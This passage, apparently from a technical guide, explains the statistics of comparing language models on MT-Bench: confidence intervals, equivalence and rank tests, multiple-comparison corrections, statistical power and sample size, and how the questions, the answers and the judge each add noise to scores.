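### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

A gap that falls short of the threshold doesn't show that the two models perform equally well. Such a gap would be unsurprising if the models were equal, but it would also be unsurprising under many other assumptions. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, estimates that around half of scientific papers wrongly present a non-significant result as showing no effect.

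A confidence interval on the difference shows this. For Vicuna-33B and WizardLM-30B, with the assumed standard deviation and a correlation of 0.5, the interval is 0.33 ± 0.52, or −0.19 to 0.85. It contains zero, so the difference isn't significant. But it also includes everything from a small WizardLM lead to a Vicuna lead of 0.8, which would be a large difference between two chat models. The best estimate is still 0.33, not zero. For Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the interval is −0.45 to 0.59, so either model could be ahead by nearly half a point.

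A researcher who wants to show that two models are about equally good needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the researcher decides on the smallest gap that would matter, then tests whether the true gap is below that limit in both directions. Halsey explains that this is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits. The level is 90% rather than 95% because the method uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

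MT-Bench is too small for most pairs of models to pass such a test with tight limits. If a gap of 0.3 would matter, the limits are 0.3 on either side of zero. With a standard error of 0.27 on the difference, the 90% interval extends 0.44 to each side, so it would cross the limits even if the two models had identical scores. With grades like Qwen's, it extends 0.33, which is still too far. Two models could pass only if their grades were as consistent as GPT-5.2's and their scores differed by less than about 0.09. For most models, a single run therefore can't establish either that a gap of 0.3 is real or that there is no gap that large.

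The same confusion affects papers that compare several methods with one baseline. If method X beats the baseline by 0.55 and method Y beats it by 0.50, and the threshold is 0.52, only X has a significant gain. This is no evidence that X is better than Y, because the gap between them is 0.05. Greenland and colleagues describe two trials that both find a difference of exactly 3, but only the trial with a standard error of 1 is significant, while the one with a standard error of 2 is not. To claim that X is better than Y, the researcher has to test the difference between them.

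### What readers can conclude from a published table

Readers can rarely run the paired test themselves, because it requires every model's grade on every question, and papers usually print only averages. In the results table of the original MT-Bench paper, for example, Zheng and colleagues listed average scores of 5.95, 6.04 and 6.00 for three versions of Vicuna-7B trained on different amounts of data, without standard errors. Readers can't calculate from those averages how often one version beat another on the same question.

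If a paper gives standard errors, a reader can run the unpaired test. Two models' grades nearly always correlate positively, so a gap that passes this test would almost certainly pass the paired test too. If the gap fails, the paired test could still go either way. Wang notes this problem in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. The report's margins of error on HumanEval are around 7 points, so a gap must be at least about 10 points to pass the unpaired test, and many of the gaps are smaller.

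Nicholls also shows that, for any correlation between the two models' scores, the standard error of the gap is at least the difference between the models' standard errors and at most their sum. For models with standard errors of 0.20 and 0.13, the minimum is 0.07, so a gap below about 0.14 can't be significant. When the two standard errors are equal, the minimum is zero, so the standard errors alone can't rule out significance for any gap.

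When a paper reports no standard errors, a reader can use one from a similar model and apply Wang's rule of thumb, which sets the threshold at about twice the standard error of one score. For a model like Qwen 2.5 7B, that is 0.4. The gaps reported by Li and Xu (2026) and Qu et al. (2026) are about 0.2, half that size. If the grades in those papers varied as much as Qwen's, the two models' grades would need a correlation of about 0.87 or higher for a gap of 0.2 to be significant. This estimate is rough, since grades from a different judge may vary more or less, but it is good enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the gap is real.

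The maximum possible standard error is enough to show that a large gap is significant, without borrowing figures from elsewhere. For two scores near 7.5, it is about 0.45 each, so a gap above 1.3 passes the unpaired test for any possible set of grades. In the table from Zheng and colleagues, the chat training that turned LLaMA-7B into Vicuna-7B raised its score from 2.74 to at least 5.95, which is significant whatever the individual grades were. The three Vicuna versions differ by at most 0.09. For a difference that small to be significant, the two versions' grades would have to have a correlation of about 0.97, even if they varied as little as Qwen's.

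## Which intervals and tests hold up with 80 skewed grades?

The significance thresholds for MT-Bench assume that an average of 80 grades roughly follows a bell curve. This assumption works well for the gap between two models, but for a single model's score it produces an interval that is about the right width and tends to sit slightly too high. Many chat benchmarks use the bootstrap instead, which is no more accurate with 80 questions.

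### Why grades strain the usual formula

Grades are whole numbers no higher than 10, and a good model's grades bunch near the top. Using whole numbers does little harm, because an average of 80 grades can still move in steps of 0.0125. The ceiling matters more, because a good model can score six points below its average on a bad answer but can't score six points above it on a good one. Its grades therefore have a long tail only on the low side. Skewness measures this imbalance, and is 0 for symmetric data and negative when the long tail is on the low side. Model A, the invented model with a first-turn score of 8.225, has a skewness of about −1.7.

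By the central limit theorem, the distribution of an average approaches a bell curve as the number of independent draws grows, but the theorem doesn't specify how many draws are enough for a close match.

With skewed data, it can take thousands of observations before an interval based on the average and standard deviation is accurate, as Hesterberg (2014) explains in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*. This is because errors in the average and the standard deviation are correlated. If the 80 questions include unusually few that the model fails, its score is too high and its grades also look less variable, so the interval may be too short to reach down to the true value. If they include unusually many failures, the score is too low, but the grades vary more, which makes the interval wide enough to reach the true value.

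By Hesterberg's approximation, with model A's skewness and 80 questions, a 95% t-interval would lie entirely above the true score about 4% of the time and entirely below it about 1% of the time, instead of 2.5% each. The total error rate is still close to 5%, but the intervals that miss usually overstate the model's score. Bringing both rates to between 2.25% and 2.75% would take about 3,200 questions.

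### The dispute over the central limit theorem

Statisticians judge an interval method by its coverage, which is how often its intervals contain the true average. They measure coverage by simulating many samples from a population whose true average they know.

Miller considers the central-limit formula sufficient for any benchmark with many questions, and the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against the formula for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 small benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 or 100 right-or-wrong questions each. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short.

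Part of the problem is that the formula fails near the ends of the scale. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, its results don't vary, so the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never make a mistake. For right-or-wrong questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for percentages.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Bowyer and colleagues accept the formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions and deliberately name no exact cutoff. MT-Bench, with 80 questions, is small enough for their objection to apply. But all their simulations used right-or-wrong answers or measures built from them, so their 92.5% doesn't directly apply to grades on a ten-point scale.

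Their warning applies most clearly to MT-Bench's category scores, which each average only ten questions. In the worked example, the humanities score of 9.5 has a 95% interval from 8.99 to 10.01, which extends past the maximum grade of 10. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) sets a minimum of 15 items for any interval, which would rule out intervals for category scores.

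### How the percentile bootstrap works

The bootstrap estimates how much a score would vary by drawing new samples from the grades themselves. Its simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, works like this for a single-turn score:

1. Draw 80 grades at random from the model's 80 grades, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some grades will appear two or three times, and on average about 29 won't appear at all.
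2. Calculate the average of this resample.
3. Repeat the first two steps 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 averages and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the rest is the 95% interval.

*Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing language models, describes the same procedure with 1,000 resamples. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 so that two people who analyze the same grades get nearly the same interval. More resamples don't add information about the model, because they all come from the same 80 grades.

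Resampling has to match the benchmark's design. For an overall score, the researcher draws whole questions, each with its two grades. For a comparison, the researcher keeps both models' grades on each question together, which preserves their correlation. The researcher can also draw ten questions from each category, but a bootstrap within groups of ten underestimates the standard error by about 5%.

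The percentile bootstrap works for almost any statistic and doesn't assume a bell curve. Hesterberg considers it backward to prefer the method for small samples, as many people do for these reasons. If the original 80 questions include too few failures, so will the resamples. Unlike the t-interval, the percentile bootstrap also doesn't account for uncertainty in the standard deviation. With 80 symmetric grades, its interval is about 2% narrower than the t-interval. With skewed grades, the interval shifts in the right direction, but only by about a third of the amount needed.

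### What simulations show near 80 items

Arawjo tested these methods on samples of 15 to 100 items, the range that matters for MT-Bench. The simulations covered right-or-wrong results, continuous scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. Arawjo generated artificial data in many shapes, including ratings clustered near the top of the scale and ratings split between the two ends. For right-or-wrong and continuous scores, Arawjo also drew small samples from large real benchmarks and treated each benchmark's full average as the true value. Arawjo did not run this check for ratings because it was hard to find large benchmarks that use them.

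The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals with 80 items on the artificial data. The last column gives the worst result across all scenarios and sample sizes.

| Method | One score, continuous | One score, ratings | Paired gap, ratings | Paired gap, ratings, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 93.5% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 70.3% |
| Smooth bootstrap | 95.2% | 96.1% | 96.2% | 70.3% |
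| t-interval | 93.7% | about 95% | 95.1% | 74.0% |
| Logit-t interval | 95.0% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 89.0% |

The smooth bootstrap resamples from a smoothed version of the data. The logit-t interval, which Arawjo recommends for single scores, is an ordinary t-interval computed on a scale that is stretched near its ends so that it has no ceiling, then converted back to the original scale. The interval therefore can't extend past 10, and when the score is high, it extends further below the score than above it.

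For paired gaps between ratings, Arawjo recommends a Bayesian method called the normal-inverse-gamma interval. It starts with a weak assumption about the gap, weighted like roughly one extra question, and updates it with the data. Its coverage at 80 items was also 95.1%, and its intervals were about 5% narrower than the t-interval's on average across sample sizes. Its worst-case coverage was 87.3%. Arawjo ran each paired scenario only 300 times, so even a perfect method would probably have shown a worst case of about 91% by chance, but the figures near 70% are too low for chance to explain.

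Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, with a partial exception for the smooth version. The case against them is strongest for right-or-wrong data, where the percentile bootstrap's coverage for paired gaps was only 87.2% at 80 items. For ratings, coverage was about half a percentage point too low, which would hardly affect anyone's conclusions. BCa, a more elaborate version that adjusts for skewness, isn't a reliable fix. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that it improved intervals for a single model's accuracy, but in Arawjo's simulations it did slightly worse than the percentile bootstrap on paired gaps between ratings.

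MT-Bench's scale has ten steps instead of five, and its grades can be more skewed than any of the simulated ratings. Arawjo made those ratings by rounding data from bell-shaped distributions or mixtures of them, and the most skewed distribution has a skewness of about 0.8 in absolute value, half that of model A's grades. Some of the continuous data were closer to a strong chat model's grades, with 70% of the scores at the maximum and the rest spread below it. The t-interval's true coverage for a single MT-Bench score is therefore probably between the two figures in the table, at 94% or 95%.

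All these simulations measure sampling error in the scores as given, although Arawjo found that a biased judge can cause many more false positives.

### How much the choice changes an interval

For model A, the choice of method moves the ends of the interval by less than 0.1 points:

| Method | 95% interval for a score of 8.225 |
|---|---|
| 1.96 standard errors | 7.70 to 8.75 |
| t-interval | 7.69 to 8.76 |
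| Percentile bootstrap | about 7.68 to 8.72 |
| Logit-t interval | 7.63 to 8.70 |
| t-interval corrected for skewness | 7.62 to 8.68 |

The last two methods work differently but give nearly the same result, which is a good reason to prefer the logit-t interval for a single high score. All of these intervals are about one point wide, so choosing the wrong one would be a much smaller mistake than ignoring the link between a question's two turns or reporting no interval.

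The choice matters even less for the gap between two models. Both have a long tail of failures, but subtracting B's grades from A's largely balances the tails, because questions that only A fails give large negative differences and questions that only B fails give large positive ones. If the two models fail about equally often, the differences are nearly symmetric and the t-interval works well. So the earlier thresholds for a paired test still apply.

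The exception is a pair of models whose scores differ on very few questions, such as two versions of the same model. If 75 of the 80 differences are zero, the result depends on the other five, which give any formula little information to use. The simulated t-interval probably did worst in cases like this.

### Tests based on ranks

Some researchers use tests that compare wins or ranks instead of averages. The sign test counts only how many questions each model wins. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test drops ties, ranks the remaining differences by size and compares the total rank of model A's wins with that of model B's. A loss by eight points therefore counts for more than a loss by one, but not necessarily eight times as much.

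In Arawjo's simulations, the Wilcoxon test and the paired t-test performed almost identically on ratings. With 75 or 100 items, both produced false positives 4.9% of the time. Across all sample sizes, the t-test detected 49% of real differences, the Wilcoxon test 47% and the sign test 41%. Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon test because it is slightly more conservative in very small samples and doesn't assume a normal distribution.

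The Wilcoxon signed-rank test can find a significant difference between two models with identical MT-Bench scores. Suppose model A beats model B by one point on 30 questions, loses by six points on five and ties on the other 45. A's gains and losses are both 30 points, so the models' average scores are equal. Yet the Wilcoxon test gives p < 0.01, and the sign test gives an even smaller p-value.

The test is working correctly, since A does win more often. But *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) points out that the Wilcoxon test assumes symmetric differences. The differences here are not symmetric. Arawjo's tests for false positives couldn't reveal this problem because they used pairs of models whose differences were symmetric by design. A researcher who reports a gap between average scores should test that gap with the paired t-test.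 A rank test suits a claim that one model gives the better answer more often.

### Comparing many models

Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level produces 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 false positives on average. The chance of at least one is roughly 60%. It would be 90% if the tests were independent, but each model appears in nine of them, so false positives tend to cluster.

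Even equally good models will therefore get different scores. With grades like model A's and a correlation of 0.5 between models, the best and worst of ten equally good models would typically be about 0.6 points apart. With grades like those of Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap would be about 0.4 points. Comparing the best and worst of ten training methods can easily produce a gap of that size even if none of them has any effect.

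The Šidák correction, which Arawjo recommends for intervals below 100 items, makes each test stricter so that the chance of any false positive stays at about 5%. If 45 independent tests each have a false positive rate of a, the chance of no false positives is (1 − a)⁴⁵. Setting this equal to 0.95 gives a = 0.00114, so each comparison needs a 99.89% interval instead of a 95% one, and the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 3.25. For models with grades like A's and a correlation of 0.5, the smallest significant gap on the first turn rises from 0.52 to 0.87.

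Researchers can lower this large threshold by planning fewer comparisons. If a paper compares only its new method with nine rivals, it needs nine tests instead of 45, and the threshold is 0.74. More refined corrections help less. On simulated ratings, the Romano-Wolf method, which uses resampling to account for correlations between tests, found the best model significantly better than every other in 40.5% of cases, compared with 38.2% for the simple Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests.

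Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix an inaccurate interval. Arawjo compared eight prompts for a small language model on samples of 20 right-or-wrong items, which gives 28 pairs. After the Šidák correction, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals missed the true difference about 90% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The correction sets a stricter confidence level for each interval, which depends on the extreme ends of the distribution, and 20 items are too few to estimate those.

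Machine-learning researchers have often used another approach, the Nemenyi test, which ranks all the models on each item and compares their average ranks. Two models differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than a critical difference, which *MARS* (2026), a paper proposing an alternative, gives as

critical difference = q × √( k(k + 1) / 6N )

Here k is the number of models, N is the number of items and q is a constant from a standard table. For ten models and 80 questions, the critical difference is about 1.5 places.

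The test is a poor fit for MT-Bench. It treats marginal and substantial differences alike, as *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) notes. It is also very conservative with ratings. Its false positive rate with them in Arawjo's simulations was 0.6% instead of 5%.

Worse, the result of comparing two models can depend on which other models are in the table. Benavoli and colleagues give an example in which A beats B by 30 points on ten datasets and loses by 30 points on ten others, so the two are tied on their own. But B becomes significantly better when three more models are added that mostly rank between A and B on the datasets B wins and outside them on the datasets A wins. Benavoli and colleagues recommend using tests that depend only on the two models being compared, then correcting for the number of pairs.

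### Rank bands

A leaderboard can show the results of all these tests by grouping models into rank bands, so that no two models in a band differ significantly. The table below groups seven models from LMSYS's June 2023 leaderboard this way, assuming that every model's grades vary as much as model A's and that the correlation between models is 0.5. With the Šidák correction for 21 pairs, two overall scores must then be at least 0.70 apart for the difference to be significant.

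| Model | Overall score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.94 | 2 |
| Claude-v1 | 7.90 | 2 |
| Vicuna-33B | 7.12 | 3 |
| WizardLM-30B | 7.01 | 3 and 4 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.39 | 4 |
| WizardLM-13B | 6.35 | 4 |

WizardLM-30B is in two bands because it is statistically tied with both Vicuna-33B above it and Vicuna-13B below it, but Vicuna-33B is significantly better than Vicuna-13B. A leaderboard that allowed each model only one band could not show all three results.

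Without the correction, the threshold would be 0.45, and WizardLM-30B would be significantly better than both models in band 4. The seven models would then fall into four separate bands. With or without the correction, the order of models within a band could easily be due to chance.

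## How many prompts does it take to detect a small gap?

With grades like those of the invented models A and B, an 80-question test reliably detects only true gaps of about 0.75 points or more. Detecting a true gap of 0.2 takes about 1,100 questions, and 0.1 takes about 4,500.

The minimum detectable difference of 0.75 is higher than the 0.52 threshold for a significant first-turn gap because the threshold applies to the observed gap, which chance can push above or below the true one. If the true gap were exactly 0.52, only about half of all 80-question tests would give a significant result. A test's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when a true gap of a given size exists, so its power here would be about 50%. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and the minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that gives a test this much power.

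### The sample-size formula

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions in a paired comparison:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- n is the number of questions.
- δ is the true gap that the researcher wants to detect.
- α is the false positive rate. At 5%, z_α/2 is 1.96.
- β is the chance of missing a true gap of size δ. For 80% power it is 20%, and z_β is 0.84.
- ω² is the variance, from question to question, of the difference between the two models' long-run average grades. It is large if A is better on some questions and B on others.
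- σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's grade varies when it answers the same question again.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers that each model gives per question.

The true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The 1.96 is the significance threshold, and the extra 0.84 puts 80% of tests above it. Solving for n, the number of prompts, gives the formula.

If each model answers once, the middle bracket is the variance of the paired differences, which is 5.7 for models A and B at a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a gap of 0.2 then takes 2.80² × 5.7 / 0.2², or about 1,120 questions. The tables show other cases and the effect of halving the variance.

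| Questions | Detectable gap, variance 5.7 | Detectable gap, variance 2.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (MT-Bench) | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 500 (Arena-Hard-Auto) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 805 (AlpacaEval) | 0.24 | 0.17 |

| True gap | Questions needed, variance 5.7 | Questions needed, variance 2.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 500 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 1,120 | 560 |
| 0.1 | 4,470 | 2,240 |

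Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval don't use grades from 1 to 10, so their rows show what gap you could detect with the same number of prompts if a judge graded the answers as on MT-Bench.

Halving the variance halves the number of questions needed to detect a given gap, but for a fixed number of questions it lowers the detectable gap by only 29%. The lower variance is fairly realistic for papers on training methods. If two models had two-turn grades that varied as much as Qwen 2.5 7B's, with a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their grades on each question would have a variance of about 3.3. If one of them were truly better by 0.2, a typical gap in such papers, an 80-question test would have about a 17% chance of finding a significant difference.

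The variance in the formula must be that of the differences between the two models' scores on each question. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns that multiplying one model's variance by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two models' scores, gives only half the required number of questions. Ignoring the correlation gives too many questions. Across 40 pairs of models on right-or-wrong tests, the unpaired calculation gave a median of 2.15 times as many as the paired one.

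Miller advises that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. In the example behind this advice, detecting a gap of 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1 takes 969 questions. The example uses a variance of 1/9, which repeats the error about a correlation of 0.5. The correct variance, 1/12, gives about 730 questions. But the example also assumes that a model always gets the same score on the same question. Adding the variation between answers that Miller assumes in another example raises the number to about 3,600, so 1,000 questions may well be too few.

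### Why significant gaps from small tests are too large

A significant result from an underpowered test usually overestimates the true gap. Suppose A is truly 0.2 better than B, and 1,000 teams each compare the two models on a different set of 80 questions. About 113 teams will find a significant lead for A. Since only gaps above 0.52 are significant, each of these teams will overestimate the lead by a factor of at least 2.6. Another three teams will find a significant lead for B, the worse model. The average size of these 116 gaps is 0.65, more than three times the true gap.

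If each team used 1,120 questions instead, about 800 teams would find a significant lead for A, and they would overestimate the lead by only about 12% on average.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) gives a similar example with right-or-wrong answers. A new model is truly 2 percentage points better than an old one, and the two agree on 90% of questions. With 500 questions, the power is about 25% and significant results exaggerate the gain by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1. If researchers publish only their significant results, the published gains from small tests will be too large on average.

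Researchers should choose the gap they want to detect before running the test. As Card and colleagues point out, power calculated afterwards from the observed gap adds no information, because it is only another form of the p-value.

Picking the top model on a leaderboard also exaggerates its score, even when no significance test is involved, because the top model has usually been lucky as well as good. Among ten equally good models with grades like A's and a correlation of 0.5, the winner's score would be about 0.3 too high on average. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2, and found top scores between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 new records on that benchmark in 2025 beat the previous record by less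 than that.

### Underpowered tests in language research

Years before MT-Bench, Card and colleagues showed that low power was common in language research. They examined GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. On its three smallest tests, the average improvement claimed for new models was well below the minimum detectable difference. One of these, MRPC, had 1,725 items and could reliably detect gains of about 1.6 percentage points, but the average claimed gain was 0.6. Typical gains on the larger tests were big enough to detect. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate power.

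Their survey of human ratings is closer to MT-Bench. It covered 117 comparisons, from papers at a 2019 conference, in which people rated the output of language systems on a scale, and 69% used 100 items or fewer. In simulations based on typical rating data, the most common design, 100 items with three raters each, had too little power unless the true gap was at least a fifth of the scale, or 1.8 points on a scale from 1 to 10. This is more than twice the 0.75 for models A and B, partly because the simulations include differences between raters.

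Later work has found the same problem on much larger benchmarks. Kotawala examined MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, and compared each of the top ten models on a leaderboard with the next one down. Four of the nine gaps were too small to detect with 80% power, and two of these were a tenth of a percentage point or less. On another test, with 10,042 questions, a gap of 0.46 points was barely significant by one method (p = 0.049). A barely significant gap is about 1.96 standard errors, but 80% power requires 2.80, so the test had about half the questions it needed. If the true gap were the same as the observed one, a new set of questions of the same size would show a significant gap only about half the time.

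Benchmarks for AI agents often have only a few dozen tasks, each scored pass or fail. For an exact test to show a significant difference between two agents, one must pass at least six tasks that the other fails, even if the reverse never happens. With 48 tasks, the smallest gap that can be significant is therefore 12.5 percentage points. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) estimates that 80% power requires a true gap of 20.7 points. On a benchmark with 33 tasks, the gap between the best and worst agents was smaller than the minimum for significance, so no two agents could differ significantly.

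In *The Resolution Blind Spot*, Zhang and Fan (2026) had a judge compare each pair of answers in both orders, and they dropped ties and verdicts that changed with the order. They calculated that 144 prompts can reliably detect a win rate of about 63%, but not one much closer to 50%. Detecting a win rate of 55% takes about 983 prompts if a fifth of the verdicts are dropped. The verdict changed with the order on about 12% of prompts for very different models and on as much as 21.5% for similar ones. Comparisons between similar models therefore lose more verdicts, even though they need more to detect a difference.

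Zhang and Fan had earlier discarded a new version of their model because it tied the version in use, 61 to 61, on a judged test of 144 prompts. When they later gave both versions 1,359 multiple-choice questions, the discarded one got 70.8% right and the other 67.9%, a significant difference. The tie was weak evidence that the two versions were equally good, although a larger judged test might also have ended in a tie, since writing a good explanation and picking the right option are different skills.

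A test with low power can also miss a real effect. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its prompt. An early version, which tested three judges from one company, found that wording had no effect on factuality judgments, but results from 24 judges did not support that conclusion.

### What more prompts cannot fix

Adding questions reduces only errors that vary from question to question. Suppose A and B are equally good, but the judge overrates A's answers by 0.2 on average because of their style. A significance test can't distinguish this bias from a true lead of 0.2. The difference will be significant about 12% of the time with 80 questions, about 80% of the time with 1,120, and almost always with 4,500. A larger benchmark therefore makes a false conclusion more likely in this case. If the judge overrates both models by the same amount, the gap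 between them stays correct.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) simulated a related problem using 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, three judges and five wordings of the grading prompt. The true value was the average over all judges and wordings. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time. The extra matches narrowed the interval around the average for that one judge and wording, and that average differed from the true value.

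Adding more questions of the same kind also doesn't make a benchmark more representative. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test with no coded hate speech. Its result would be precise but would cover only part of the problem.

Writing variants of existing questions enlarges a benchmark easily, but variants add less information than new questions because they form clusters. Kotawala uses the standard correction, which multiplies the required number of questions by 1 + (m − 1) × c, where m is the number of questions in a cluster and c is the correlation between their paired differences. With ten versions of every MT-Bench question and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 5.5. The 800 questions would provide only as much information as about 145 independent ones, and the smallest detectable gap would be 0.55 instead of 0.24.

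### How to spend a fixed budget

If a researcher can collect 800 graded answers per model, it is usually best to ask 800 different questions once each. Repeated answers average out random variation in a model's answers, but new questions do this equally well and also average out the differences between questions. The table assumes that a third of the variance of 5.7 comes from lasting differences between questions (ω² = 1.9) and the rest from variation in the two models' answers and grades (1.9 each).

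| Questions | Answers per question | Total answers per model | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 | 0.27 |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | 0.24 |

Even an unlimited number of answers to the same 80 questions would lower the detectable gap only to 0.43.

Messing found a similar advantage for new questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. At the same budget, asking every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from adding new questions until none were left and then varying the wording of the prompt.

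Repeated answers still help when writing good questions is expensive, or when a researcher has to use MT-Bench as it is. Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, averaging many answers per problem lowers the smallest significant gap in a paired test from 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing which tasks to repeat and how to divide a budget between new tasks and repeated runs. On another programming benchmark, the method's confidence intervals were typically 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling, about the same improvement as doubling the budget.

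The number of questions needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of the true gap. If harder questions doubled the gap and left the variance unchanged, a quarter as many would be enough. But harder questions usually increase the variance too. Model A's grades have a standard deviation of 0.71 on the humanities questions and 3.62 on the maths questions. Assuming the correlation between models is the same in both categories, a maths question is more informative only if the gap is at least five times as large in maths.

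Harder questions also change what the score measures, since a model can lead on difficult maths and be no better at everyday conversation. The questions in Arena-Hard-Auto were chosen to separate models, but this approach has had mixed results elsewhere. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) used methods from school testing to remove questions that did little to distinguish good models from bad ones, and this barely reduced the noise in the scores.

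Wang considers when a very small but very hard test could be enough. Solving a single famous open problem is strong evidence if nobody expected the model to solve it. But once several models can solve some of the problems on a test, comparing them takes as many questions as on any other test with the same gap and variance.

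## How much of the noise comes from the questions, the answers and the judge?

In a single MT-Bench run with one judge, most of the noise in a model's score comes from the questions and from how the judge scores particular answers. Random variation in the model's own answers adds little. For GPT-5.2, these three sources contribute about 50%, 44% and 6% of the variance. Switching judges can move the score by much more, often by half a point or more, but a good part of that shift cancels when the same judge grades both models in a comparison.

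### The parts of a grade

Zhu and colleagues treat each grade as a sum:

grade = panel average + question effect + answer effect + judge offset + residual

The panel average is the score that a whole panel of judges would give the model over an unlimited supply of similar questions. The other parts are departures from it:

- The question effect is how much higher or lower the model usually scores on this question.
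- The answer effect is how much better or worse this answer is than the model's usual answer to the question.
- The judge offset is how far this judge's average grade for the model lies above or below the panel's.
- The residual is whatever remains, including random variation in the judge's grading and lasting disagreements about particular questions.

For example, GPT-5.2's panel average is 8.72, and Gemini 3 Flash grades it 0.99 points higher than the panel does. Suppose GPT-5.2 usually scores 0.9 points below its average on a hard question, but this time its answer is 0.2 points better than usual. The first four parts add up to 8.72 − 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.99 = 9.01. If the judge's grade, averaged over the two turns, is 8.5, the residual is about −0.5.

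*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) describes the kind of lasting disagreement between judges that ends up in the residual. Five models graded answers from a company's chatbot. Two Claude models scored one answer close to zero for relevance and accuracy because it described business tools instead of the assistant's own abilities, while the GPT and Gemini judges rated it highly. Grading the answer again would not resolve the disagreement, because each group interprets the question the same way each time.

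If the effects are independent, their variances add up:

variance of the score = V_question / n + V_answer / (n × m) + V_residual / (n × m × K) + (V_judge / K) × (T − K) / (T − 1)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number of answers per question, and K is the number of judges who grade every answer, drawn from a panel of T. More questions shrink the first three terms, more answers per question shrink the second and third, and more judges shrink the third and fourth. The fourth term, which comes from the judges, doesn't contain n or m, so adding questions or answers doesn't reduce it.

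The last fraction equals 1 when one judge grades and 0 when the whole panel does. The judge term disappears with a full panel only because the formula takes that panel's average as the target, so it doesn't include how much the average would change with a different panel.

The formula also slightly overstates how much repeated answers reduce the noise. If one judge marks down the way a model handles a certain question, ten answers to that question will all get low grades, so this part of the residual doesn't shrink with m.

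### The MT-Bench measurements

Zhu and colleagues estimated the variances from the grades that their five models gave themselves and one another, 4,000 question-level grades per model.

| Model | Question | Answer | Residual | Judge offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.634 | 0.076 | 0.564 | 0.339 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.393 | 0.000 | 0.830 | 0.427 |
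| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.882 | 0.238 | 1.130 | 0.503 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.530 | 0.266 | 1.486 | 0.947 |

For a single run with a given judge, the judge term drops out and the other three variances are each divided by 80. GPT-5.2's score therefore has a variance of (0.634 + 0.076 + 0.564) / 80 = 0.0159 and a standard error of 0.13. For Qwen, the three variances sum to 3.282, which gives a standard error of 0.20. The significance thresholds for both models are based on these standard errors.

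Random variation in the answers accounts for at most 11% of this variance in any of the five models. The zeros for Gemini and Claude mean the method could not separate their answer variance from the residual, not that they gave identical answers every time. For Gemini, Claude and Llama, the residual is larger than the question variance.

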